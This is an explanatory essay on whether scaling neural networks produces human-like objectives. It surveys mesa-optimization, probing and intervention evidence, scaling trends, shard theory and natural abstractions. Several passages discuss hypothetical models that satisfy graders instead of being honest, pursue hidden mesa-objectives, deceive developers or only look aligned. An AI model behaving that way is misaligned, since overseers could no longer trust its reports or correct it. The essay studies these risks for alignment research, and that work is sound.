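# Does Scaling AI Produce Objectives Represented the Way Humans Represent Theirs?

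## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, so nobody writes down what the finished system aims at. Researchers disagree about what aims, if any, training produces and what form they take inside the network.

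AI has improved largely because developers have trained larger networks on more data with more computing power. Some people infer that systems built this way will come to represent their objectives roughly as humans represent theirs. Others agree that large networks learn human concepts, but deny that this determines what objectives the networks have. Still others expect learned objectives to differ from ours. The answer affects how far people could trust a capable system in situations its developers never tested.

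Set out as an argument, the scale-based position runs:

1. Capability comes mainly from scale, meaning larger networks, more data and more compute, and much less from new designs.
2. Scale pushes different learners towards the same internal solutions.
3. This covers objectives as well as facts about the world.
4. So large systems represent objectives roughly as humans do.

Someone can accept that capability comes from scale and that large networks settle on similar descriptions of the world, yet still doubt that this similarity extends to objectives. Two chess players can see a position the same way while one plays to win and the other plays to let a child win. The argument also requires the human brain to be one of the "different learners". If the networks all settled on a solution that no person shares, the conclusion would not follow.

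### How training works

A neural network takes in text as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results on, and the last layer produces an output, such as a guess at the next word. The adjustable multipliers are the network's parameters. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion of them. The numbers passed between layers while the network runs are its internal activity. A representation is a pattern in that activity that carries information about something and that later processing can use.

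*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes training as a loop. The parameters start out random. The network makes predictions, a formula measures how wrong they are (the "loss"), and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The training objective is the quantity this loop improves.

Language models begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of mostly human-written text. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, describes the order in which such a model improves. It first learns letter frequencies, then words, then which words go together, and only much later things like keeping a character dead once she has died. The late improvements lower the loss only slightly. Getting every "he" and "she" right lowers it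 by less than 0.02 bits per character, while learning which letters are common lowers it by several bits. The essay conjectures that the last small reductions require reasoning about the world and about people, because nothing simpler will predict those passages.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The system produces outputs, such as answers or pieces of code, and receives scores for them. Training then adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

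### Training objective and learned objective

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to make a model honest, and human graders lower its score for every lie they catch. The training objective is that score. The trained model might steer towards honesty or towards whatever graders will accept. Both lead to the same behaviour wherever the graders can spot a lie.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the account of this gap that much later work builds on. They consider a trained network that is itself an optimizer, which by their definition means that it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. They call the training objective the "base objective" and the one inside the network the "mesa-objective". Write B for the base objective,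 M for the mesa-objective, θ for the parameters and π for the policy, the rule that links inputs to actions. If the network plans perfectly by its own lights, then

θ* = argmax over θ of E[B(π(θ))], where π(θ) = argmax over π of E[M(π | θ)].

M affects the first expression only through the policy it produces. Training scores the network's actions, so every M that yields the same actions on the training data gets the same score.

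Their toy case is a maze in which every door happens to be red. An agent rewarded for reaching doors could learn to steer towards doors or towards red things. The difference would show in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses behaves identically to one that maximises lamplight. The data do distinguish the two objectives, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but selection on behaviour doesn't use that information.

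Hubinger and colleagues also compare training with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who care about food and company and sometimes choose not to have children. They offer this only as an evocative analogy and an existence proof. Their 2019 paper is theoretical and includes no experiments on trained networks.

"Learned objective" is broader than "mesa-objective". It means whatever a trained system's behaviour is steered towards across situations, whether or not the system runs an internal search. The words "across situations" are needed because behaviour in one setting is compatible with almost any objective. As Hubinger and colleagues remark, even a bottle cap arguably "optimises" for behaving like a bottle cap.

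They hypothesise that a network's capacity is "both a blessing and a curse". A network too small to represent the training objective faithfully can at best approximate it. A larger network avoids that failure but is also more likely to become an optimizer with an objective of its own.

### Three senses of "representing an objective"

The phrase "represents honesty" can mean that a system has the value concept, so it can tell a lie from a mistake or a joke and predict which statements people would call dishonest. It can also mean that the system has an evaluative signal, an internal variable that scores situations or options as better or worse and gives a lie a lower score than the truth. Or it can mean that honesty is all or part of the system's learned objective, so it doesn't lie even when nobody checks and lying would benefit it.

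Understanding honesty, scoring deception and telling the truth can easily occur separately. A good con artist understands honesty very well. A program that flags misleading advertisements computes a score for deception, but the score only determines which advertisements it flags. And a system might tell the truth out of something like habit, with no internal variable that ranks lies below truths.

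Hubinger and colleagues make a similar distinction between two ways a network can take in information about the training objective. It can internalise the information, so that its own objective moves towards the training objective, or it can model the information as part of its picture of the world, without changing its own objective. They find it plausible that enough training in varied settings will force a network to represent the training objective in full, and they think modelling alone could be enough to achieve this. If so, a very good representation of what people want does not prove that the network is inclined to provide it.

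Philosophers draw a related distinction between representations that should fit the world, such as a map, and representations that the world should be made to fit, such as a builder's plan. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) sets out careful conditions for saying that a language model represents something, and notes that they cover only the map-like kind. So his criteria can establish that a model represents a value concept, but they were not designed to establish that it represents an objective.

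The conclusion that large systems "represent objectives roughly as humans do" is therefore modest if "objectives" refers to value concepts, since it then means that big networks understand what people care about. The bolder, disputed reading is about learned objectives, and it means that the networks will act on what people care about.

### Four grades of evidence

The weakest grade of evidence is decoding. A researcher records a model's internal activity while it processes honest and dishonest statements, then trains a simple classifier (a "probe") to tell the two apart from the activity alone. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information that distinguishes them. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. The retina carries information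 about which object a person is looking at, but in a form that needs a great deal of further processing. A state can also hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still play no part in behaviour. Decoding with a simple probe can show that information is usable, but not that the model uses it.

This grade ranks so low because correlations are easy to find. The standard measure is mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Yetman observes that his map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the printing works as well as about the streets, although nobody uses the information about the ink to navigate. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can have high mutual information with a variable without having any state whose role in the system depends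 on what that state is about.

A second kind of evidence is whether a model arranges a set of items as people do, for instance whether both place a white lie closer to tact than to fraud. Researchers usually test this with a representational similarity score, which measures how similarly two systems arrange the same items. Unlike decoding, this provides evidence of human-likeness, which the claim requires. However, similarity analysis assumes that each system could use the format and doesn't test whether it does, which is why Baker and colleagues put it on the same level as decoding.

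Causal intervention does test that. The researcher changes the internal pattern and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Yetman stresses that the change has to make sense given what the pattern supposedly represents. Strengthening "honesty" should make a model's answers more truthful, and if it only makes them garbled, the label was wrong. But his map example shows that this grade of evidence is limited too. A traveller who holds the map upside down will reliably get lost, but is still using the map. Similarly, a liar has to know the truth in order to avoid telling it, so interfering with that knowledge would change the lies as well. A successful intervention on "honesty" therefore shows that the system uses the concept, but not what it uses it for.

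The strongest grade is persistence, meaning that the value keeps guiding behaviour in new situations, including those where nobody is checking and violating the value would bring a benefit. This is the blue-door test from the maze. It is also the hardest grade to reach, because it covers situations that may never occur, and researchers can test only a sample of them. Persistent behaviour alone is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model might stay truthful in a test because the test resembles the conditions under which graders used to catch its lies. To support the bold reading of the conclusion, a study would need to find a pattern that is arranged as in humans, changes behaviour when researchers alter it, and continues to guide behaviour in settings far from training.

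Baker and colleagues would resist calling the order given here a ranking. They think different notions of representation serve different research projects, and that researchers studying how well a network compresses images don't need to ask how its representations are used. Researchers studying objectives do need to ask this, which is the only reason for the order.

### Larger models have also read more

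Nearly all the evidence on scale is confounded because larger models have usually also been trained on more human text. The standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × units of text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for using compute efficiently, which is to increase parameters and text in equal proportion. Under this method, a hundredfold increase in compute produces a network ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text.

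If a study finds that bigger models have more humanlike internal representations, there are two possible explanations. Scale may push any learner, including brains, towards the same solutions. Or the bigger model may have learned from more human writing, and a network of the same size trained on something else may look nothing like us. *The Scaling Hypothesis* relies heavily on the text in its argument. It says that people constantly produce data that relies on logic, causality and history, so a model that learns to predict the data has to learn those too. That explains capability well, but it makes it harder to attribute the resemblance to scale itself.

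Researchers can separate the effects of parameter count and training text by varying one while holding the other fixed. Comparisons between commercial models seldom allow this, and developers sometimes make the effects even harder to separate by training small models on text generated by a larger one.

### Does capability come mainly from scale?

The premise that capability comes mainly from scale is the easiest of the three to check, though the name "scaling hypothesis" covers several claims. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes a strong version, in which training ever larger networks is enough once somebody has found an architecture that scales, and more sophisticated behaviour emerges because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In its weak version, researchers still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "strong" and "weak" differently.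 Their weak version is that error on unseen data falls as a power law of compute, with an exponent somewhere between −0.07 and −0.35 in the early studies. At −0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the error. Their strong version is that new abilities appear, unpredictably, as the error falls. They consider the power law falsifiable but uninteresting on its own. They find the claim about abilities interesting, but think it can't be falsified as it stands because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Neither version covers objectives, and a falling error curve shows only that prediction is improving.

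The best statistical support comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the top scorers on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it attributes 80–90% of performance to training compute, which grew roughly 5,000-fold at the frontier over the period. But across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation, and two models from the same company can differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency.

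Their data, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the best model, end just before GPT-5 broke the pattern of growth in model size. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, was not. Epoch AI (2025), in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, estimates that GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the stages after pretraining, where new reinforcement-learning methods for "reasoning" gave better returns. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

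It seems too strong to call this the end of scaling, as some commentators did. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was rising at the time. Post-training was also being scaled up, from a low base, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once the easy gains ran out.

The episode does show that methods matter a good deal, and estimates of algorithmic progress support this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale C and fitted C = k log F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. They find that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50, or about ninefold if they count only the most efficient models at each moment. At constant compute, better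 methods would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, while the frontier has been gaining 0.55. By these central estimates, methods account for about half of the pace, far more than Mertens and colleagues attribute to them. However, the two analyses use different benchmarks and periods, and Ho and colleagues' range is wide, so the difference may not be a contradiction.

Treating scale and design as competing explanations may also be a mistake. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 from individual innovations. Two changes made up 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale): the move from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a better balance between parameters and data. The advantage of both grows with compute, and a design whose advantage depends on scale supports both sides of the dispute. In their experiments,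 the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. These networks had under 30 million parameters, so the figures for frontier scale are extrapolations.

As of 2026, no developer reaches the frontier without enormous compute, so the premise holds in that sense, but it is false if it means that new methods contribute little. The four-step argument could still hold after that correction, since it depends on networks being large and capable, however efficiently they were trained. The change in how developers use compute is a bigger problem for the argument. In 2020, scaling up meant training a bigger network to predict more human text. By GPT-5, a growing part of the gain came from training on scores, and a premise about what scale does to a predictor of human text does not automatically apply to a network trained that way.

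## The case that scale leads to human-like objectives

The idea that neural networks might come to want things as people do is older than large language models. In *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander offers a biological argument for it that he calls uninformed speculation. The title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of a dangerous AI as a strategic agent that maximises a goal its programmers gave it. By 2016 networks were matching people at recognising faces and speech, and Alexander wondered whether this called for a different picture.

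Alexander suggests that an engineer would see a paperclip-recognising network as a tool. The desire to make paperclips would have to come from another part of the system, probably one closer to ordinary programming. A biologist would point out that the brain has no such clean division. Similar cells handle perception and motivation, and the frontal lobe, which people associate with planning and will, probably evolved from areas that handled sensation in fish. Perception and motivation also go wrong in similar ways. A mediocre option looks good beside worse ones, much as a grey shape looks white against a dark background. So if networks match the brain's sensory areas because they work in the same way, a few changes might give them a motivational system like ours. Alexander expects that system to be a jumble of desires, as in people, who can want sex without subordinating everything else to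 it.

Alexander thinks morality may work like this too. Children learn what a bird is from a few examples and corrections, without a definition, and they learn "good" and "bad" in much the same way. A network could too. The standard objection is that it might learn that happiness is good and conclude that it should forcibly inject everyone with heroin. Alexander replies only that people don't draw this conclusion, and admits he isn't sure why.

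In the four-step argument, this supports step 3, the extension from facts to objectives. It assumes much of step 2, the claim that different learners reach the same internal solutions. A machine-learning researcher who commented on the essay doubted that the resemblance to the brain was more than superficial, because other kinds of program also have layers and hierarchies, and engineers had cited the brain as inspiration both for smoothing out differences between neighbouring units and for sharpening them. The researcher still expected AI to have some animal-like qualities, reasoning that any system that perceives and acts reliably will rest on the same principles. That reasoning is a better basis for step 2 because it doesn't require anyone to have copied the brain.

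Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to Alexander that humans seem to learn morality without bizarre mistakes because we use human standards to decide what counts as bizarre. A being that valued paperclips would find us hopeless, since we refuse to count a microscopic paperclip made of a few iron atoms. He concluded that our success at learning our own morality is not evidence that brain-like systems are good at learning moralities in general. He also doubted that tangled motives would help an AI generalise well, because machine learning favours simplicity.

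This argument works against the idea that categorisation alone protects a learner from monstrous conclusions. It is less effective against the narrower idea that a learner *like us* would extend our morality as we do, because the likeness would explain the agreement. Whether networks are enough like us is an empirical question. Today's language models can easily explain what is wrong with the heroin plan. That supports Alexander's view of value concepts, but it doesn't show that anything like human motivation comes with those concepts.

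Another commenter worried that a jumble of desires wouldn't last, because a system able to modify itself would turn them into one coherent goal. Alexander thought that a system with human values might foresee this, dislike it and wait to modify itself until it knew how to avoid it. His answer works only if the system's desires are human ones, since having many desires isn't enough.

### Few good solutions and a human teacher

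Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who writes about neuroscience and AI, makes a more detailed case for step 2. In 2015 he described the brain as a "universal learning machine", in which a single powerful algorithm learns language, intuitive physics, social life and so on within a lifetime. Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, contrasts this with "evolved modularity", the view that evolution built separate circuits for each of these. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, offers some support for Cannell's view, because it repeats roughly the same arrangement of cells throughout, even though different regions handle sight, speech and mathematics.

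Cannell's first reason for expecting artificial networks to arrive at the same solutions as the brain is efficiency. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he disputes Yudkowsky's claims that the brain is badly engineered and that human minds occupy a tiny, peculiar corner of the space of possible minds. He argues that physics allows only a narrow range of designs that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, and that evolution and engineers both arrive at designs in that range. Defenders of this view estimate that the brain needs only about 10¹⁴ switching events per second, compared with perhaps 10¹⁸ in a modern graphics chip.

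Even if those numbers are right, they show that the brain is efficient, not that there are few good designs or that all good designs contain the same concepts. Current networks also differ from brains in at least one important kind of efficiency. *LLM Catapult* ranks language models as by far the most human-like AI so far, but the essay also lists their need for data as an unsolved puzzle, because people seem to learn from several orders of magnitude less.

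Cannell's other answer is that human brains produced the training data. In a common technique called distillation, engineers train one network on the outputs of another, and the new network learns to do much of what the old one can. Cannell regards language models as distillations of the language areas of many human brains. To predict human writing very well, a model has to learn the processes that produced it, including our biases and limitations. On this view, the difference in hardware between brains and computers matters little, just as two very different chips can run the same program.

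The analogy is loose, because a language model learns only from what people wrote down, and people leave out most of what they were thinking. Defenders reply that children also learn largely through language, with the same omissions. But a child already has a brain much like the speaker's, which presumably fills the gaps in a similar way. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* makes much the same argument, combining efficiency and human data, but adds the condition that the training environments be similar enough, and a good deal depends on that condition.

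### The ideal predictor

Cannell defended his position in 2023 in the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Bensinger argued, among other things, that AI systems would choose plans very differently from people, without the human peculiarities that rule out many deadly plans. Cannell answered that language models and brains should learn very similar internal models, because they learn from basically the same data, with a similar aim (predicting what comes next) and by approximately the same kind of inference.

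Another participant objected that this argument proves too much, because it would also apply to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no real computer could carry out. The method takes every program that would output the data seen so far and gives a program of length L bits the weight 2^(−L), so shorter programs count more. It then predicts whatever the programs with the most combined weight predict. It could have the same data and aim as people, and its inference would be perfect, but there is no reason to think it would represent the world as we do.

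Cannell replied that such a predictor would in effect recreate human brains. To predict human writing perfectly, it would have to simulate the writers, so its output would be what people in other possible worlds had written. The objector found this unhelpful, because people predict their friends without fully simulating them, and a simulated person inside a predictor need not be the part that makes the plans. Cannell then called the simulations a tangent. He said it mattered more that a predictor becomes an agent only when someone adds a reward function, and that agents with the same model of the world could still have conflicting rewards. He also distinguished an explicit preference for short plans from the implicit preference for simple models that a network acquires in training. He thought the implicit preference was the relevant one for whether a system thinks like a human.

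The objector seems right that data, aim and good inference aren't enough. Networks and people must also have similar limits. A learner with limited computing power can't simulate its neighbours neuron by neuron, so it relies on shortcuts such as the concepts of a belief, a promise or an insult. Cannell's argument requires networks to find the same shortcuts as people. The effect of scale is then uncertain, because a bigger network is better at finding useful shortcuts but needs them less. Cannell puts the bigger models in "somewhat different territory", comparing them to human cortex after millennia of training, perhaps ten millennia for GPT-4.

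The objector also wanted to inspect the concepts inside the models and compare them with human ones. Cannell pointed to more than a decade of work on vision, including evidence that networks and the brain's first visual area encode images in similar ways. But two systems can encode edges and textures similarly and still differ in how they represent people, and step 3 depends on similarity in the latter.

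Cannell puts a lot of weight on the data because he thinks of a mind as mainly cultural software. In a separate exchange, someone asked him whether intelligent beings from another planet would be more alien than language models, and he said they obviously would be. The questioner then imagined raising such beings on Earth, in an orphanage full of television and internet text. Cannell expected them to turn out "mostly earthlings in alien bodies", and he declined to say whether they or the language models would be closer to us. Someone who thinks inherited drives shape much of a mind will find both the orphans and the models stranger than he does.

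Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, went further in the same discussion and doubted that a general intelligence could work on principles fundamentally different from the brain's. He argued partly from inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If this bias comes largely from the data and not just from the network's design, learners with similar data should have similar biases.

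Cannell claims only that if language models are dangerous, it won't be because they are alien. He doesn't conclude that they are safe. Humans resemble one another far more closely than any model resembles them, yet he notes that they are plainly not aligned by default with each other or with humanity in general. He still finds the situation more hopeful than the alternative, because human text contains plans and value judgements, a model learns these along with everything else, and developers can choose the text. This is all he offers for step 3, and it makes a strong case that models will learn which judgements people make, but a much weaker one that those judgements will motivate them.

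### Values that genes cannot write down

Shard theory, which Pope developed with the researcher Alex Turner, tries to explain how someone comes to be moved by something. They first argue that the genome can't simply contain an instruction to reward activity in the connections that encode a learned concept, such as honesty. The brain forms those connections after birth, in a pattern that nobody could have predicted in detail, and the genome doesn't specify where that pattern will be.

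The detectors that genes can build directly are much cruder. According to Byrnes, there is some evidence that the human brainstem has an innate face detector, but it really detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Mice have an alarm for approaching birds that responds to any dark blob expanding in the upper part of their view. He thinks even a proper tree detector would be too complicated for a genome of only about 25,000 genes.

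If so, people must learn most of their values. Pope's example in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) is ice cream:

1. Genes build circuits that produce a reward signal for foods with a lot of sugar and fat.
2. Someone eats ice cream for the first time, and the circuits become active.
3. The brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led there.
4. The person is now more inclined to seek out ice cream, which no gene describes.

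In shard theory, each such learned influence on decisions is a "shard", active mainly in situations like the ones that formed it. A person has many shards, such as those for sweets, friends' approval and keeping promises, and behaviour is a kind of compromise among them. This resembles the jumble that Alexander expected, but shard theory adds an account of how it forms.

The brain seems to learn a model of its surroundings mostly by prediction, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning to direct it, and by 2023 developers were training language models in the same way. Pope stresses that they arrived at this method by looking for what worked, not by trying to imitate the brain. He adds that a tendency is easier to instil when the data contain more examples of it. Yudkowsky's example of a hard case was an AI that copies a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying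 the world as a side effect. Pope replies that there are almost no examples of people doing this but a great many of people acting on ordinary human values, so those values are vastly easier to train.

Shard theory gives a mechanism for step 3, which the arguments from efficiency and distillation don't. But it assumes that an AI's rewards and experiences are enough like ours. This matters because, in the ice cream story, the same learning algorithm would have produced a different taste if the circuits had rewarded something else. Pope's advice for preventing bad values is not to reward an AI for bad actions, but he concedes that this isn't easy because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

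Cannell and Byrnes disagree about how closely the rewards would have to match, although they agree on much else. Byrnes accepts the universal learning machine as a starting point for the neocortex and several other regions. But he thinks the evolutionarily older hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small, specialised circuits that generate our innate drives. Alexander had mentioned in passing that some motivational centres split off from sensory ones very early in vertebrate evolution, and that division is central to Byrnes's view. Byrnes estimates that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of code, an estimate Cannell called reasonable.

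Even so, Cannell thinks that most human desires, except sex, come from two general drives, one for gaining information and one for keeping options open, which he calls empowerment. A small child trying to control its surroundings soon finds that its parents' beliefs matter a great deal, and he thinks a desire for status develops from that. Byrnes objects that an infant can't work out which actions will keep its options open, so evolution had to provide specific substitutes, such as a fear of heights. He strongly believes that one of these is an innate drive for status.

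If Cannell is right, a short list of rewards might reproduce most of human motivation, whereas Byrnes's view implies that a system trained on such a list would probably lack much of it, no matter how large the network or how human its training text. Neither has a decisive experiment. They argued about why people hang landscape paintings, for example, but Byrnes admits that neither theory makes sharp predictions about that.

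Cannell also suggests how genes might get round their own limits. An old part of the brain might have a crude detector for symmetrical, human-like shapes. While the cortex learns a much richer concept of an attractive person, the detector and the concept would tend to be active at the same moments, and the brain could use this correlation to wire the concept to an innate drive. Byrnes thinks this is on the right track. The idea somewhat weakens the genome argument, since genes may be able to pick out a concept they can't describe. Evolution would then have shaped our values more than the ice cream story suggests. Developers might similarly use a crude score to pick out a rich concept that a network already has, but the score might pick out the wrong one.

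### Why the data may matter more than the training objective

Pope's point about the number of examples is part of a broader argument that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made in 2021. Shah took step 1 as his premise. If capability comes from scale, competitive developers need enormous amounts of nearly free data, and pretraining was the only known way to use it. He argued that the data then shape the model far more than the training objective does.

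One of his reasons is that training data constrain a network's parameters much as equations constrain unknowns. N independent linear equations fix the values of N unknowns, so when there are more pieces of data than parameters, the data should approximately determine the parameters. He also argues that choosing a training objective such as next-word prediction takes some tens of bits, while the dataset contributes millions. In his example, a well-behaved model writes a large body of text. A second model that learns to predict this text should be well behaved too, even though its training objective is only next-word prediction.

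It follows, Shah thinks, that a model trained to fill in missing words would end up much like one trained to predict the next word, if both had the same text. In that case neither is likely to be *trying* to predict words. A model that was trying might persuade people to become more predictable, so that its later predictions would be easier, and Shah considers this unlikely. Pope makes the same point about people. Evolution and experience have made us very good at predicting what we are about to see, but nobody sits in a dark room to make the view more predictable. (He later said that this overclaims a bit, since the brain may reward some kinds of predictability.)

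The equations don't settle the question, because they constrain only what the network does on the training data. As with the red doors in the maze, networks that agree there can behave differently elsewhere. Shah said the weakest point in his argument was the inference that the training objective mostly doesn't matter because the data have most of the influence. A critic compared training objectives to programming languages. Any program in one language has an equivalent in another, but it may be far easier to write in one of them. Similarly, some objectives might make a good outcome far more likely than others do. Shah agreed that his argument didn't rule this out.

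He also accepted a more damaging comment, that if the training objective doesn't reveal a model's actual objective, perhaps nobody knows what that objective is. The argument removes one reason to expect an inhuman objective, the idea that the model would aim only at prediction, but it gives no reason to expect a human one. That reason has to come from Cannell's idea that a model which learns from human text acquires human aims along with human knowledge.

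Future designs may also differ from the ones Shah had in mind. In *You aren't really engaging with the evidence*, a critic of the emphasis on data grants that no system can learn chemistry without some exposure to it, but expects a later advance in architecture to add a kind of agency that language models lack. Reinforcement learning is a more immediate problem for Shah's comparison of tens of bits with millions. The score determines which of the system's own outputs training reinforces, so the objective shapes the dataset, and the comparison fits reinforcement learning much less well than it fits pretraining.

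### From similar representations to similar values

Some alignment researchers have tried to connect steps 2 and 3 explicitly. They start from reports that activity inside language models can be used to predict activity in people's brains, and that larger models do this better. The argument then has three premises:

1. Further work of this kind will show that models have human-like versions of the concepts that matter for good behaviour, for instance those involved in emotion and moral judgement.
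2. The concepts a model would need in order to deceive its developers are less accessible to it, or developers can make them so, for example by erasing them.
3. Fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining, tends to build on whatever concepts are already most accessible.

Together these suggest that a model fine-tuned to behave well will use human-like value concepts to do so, because they are the easiest available concepts to use. This improves on the claim that similar representations lead to similar objectives, because it identifies the stage of training at which a concept could become an objective.

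One sceptic readily accepted the third premise but thought the second left most of the problem unsolved. The sceptic said of the first premise that studies so far showed only that researchers can roughly model brain activity from a model's activity. In the sceptic's view, the studies would be stronger evidence if the fit were close enough to reconstruct either activity from the other without losing any function.

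Better brain data also wouldn't settle whether training for honesty produces honesty or an effort to satisfy the graders. People often write about teachers, bosses and examiners, so a model trained on their writing will have a human-like concept of pleasing whoever is in charge, and that concept is probably as accessible as the concept of honesty.

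## The case that shared concepts leave the objective open

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has a detailed explanation of why very different learners should come to share concepts. But he thinks it's unlikely that sharing our concepts would lead an AI to share our aims.

### Why different learners might share concepts

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth imagines a simulation of a forest that tracks every molecule. It can predict anything a tree will do, but no simple part of it corresponds to "tree", so anyone who wanted to count the trees would first have to work out which molecules to group together. Many trained neural networks, by contrast, contain a single unit, or a simple pattern across a few units, that becomes active when the input shows a tree. Nobody builds this in, and it appears in networks with different designs and training data.

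His explanation goes like this:

1. Most details of an object make no predictable difference to anything far away. The position of each molecule in a trunk affects the nearby air, but random motion in the air wipes out the signal before it reaches an observer.
2. A small amount of information does matter at a distance. Knowing that something is a tree, for instance, also tells you a lot about other trees.
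3. A system with limited computing power predicts better if it keeps that information and discards the rest.
4. What survives at a distance depends mainly on the world, so different learners should arrive at the same summaries.

Wentworth calls such a summary a natural abstraction. The molecular simulation has none because it can afford to keep every detail.

A reviewer of the essay broadly agreed, but thought the summaries depend on the learner's biases as well as the world. Brains and networks both expect patterns to recur and to stay close together in space and time. People can form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", but it would never occur to them when looking at a person. So naturalness is probably a matter of degree. Concepts also depend on experience. In Wentworth's example, people who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but would recognise it as a distinct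 thing as soon as they moved somewhere snowy.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of the idea. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given Λ, neither observation says anything more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
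- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. It can be measured in any sizeable region of the gas, and two regions far enough apart have almost nothing else in common.

If Λ is natural, Alice can be sure that it is a function of any variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Everything X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's variable, and Λ is something they share. Conversely, Alice has this guarantee only if she can recover Λ from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, because Bob might use either one as his variable.

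The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The results usually agree, and seeing one batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

Natural variables don't always exist, and the mediation condition looks hard for values to meet. Two days in a woman's life share her accent, her memories and her job as well as her honesty, so honesty alone can't account for what they have in common. "This particular person" comes much closer, which suggests that "human" is a better candidate for a natural abstraction than "human values". The theorem also covers only what Alice and Bob predict and the variables they use to predict it, so it doesn't restrict what either of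 them wants.

### From trees to values

Wentworth suggested in 2020 that values are part of the information in the natural abstraction "human", roughly as branching patterns are part of the information in "tree". He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

Further training would then have to make the system use that representation as its target, although ratings and other data are only a proxy for what people want. Wentworth hoped the data would be good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the system to learn how people had produced the ratings. He warned that there might be no such middle ground, and gave this step a 10–20% chance, assuming the representation existed. Multiplying the estimates gives 7–14%, in line with his overall short-term figure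 of about 10%. He put the long-term figure at perhaps half that. Most of his doubt was therefore about what happens after the system has the concept. The main failure he expected was that training would optimise the system to *look* as if it was doing what people wanted.

Wentworth later said that the essay had poorly separated human values from the things humans value. People care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields. He now thinks there is at least an 85% chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He is agnostic about whether "human values" as a whole are too, partly because values differ so much between cultures. Niceness and cooperation seem like better candidates to him, though perhaps only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

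Another participant in that discussion said that most alien civilisations would have the concept of a sphere, but would have no reason to think of the exact shape of a human body until they met us. A model trained on human text has already learned about us, so it will probably represent whatever people mean by "human values" even if that isn't a natural category. But what people mean is often contradictory. The reviewer of Wentworth's essay expected that an AI maximising "human values", as the average YouTube video uses the phrase, would produce many displays of virtue and not much improvement in the world.

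In *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether goodness is a natural abstraction, the AI safety researcher Davidad argues that language models have already grasped such an abstraction, somewhere between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. He thinks the most efficient way to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. His opponent replies that neither humans nor models have found such an abstraction, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. Davidad's evidence is hard for others to check because his confidence comes largely from talking to the models and he thinks question-and-answer benchmarks can't measure what he has in mind.

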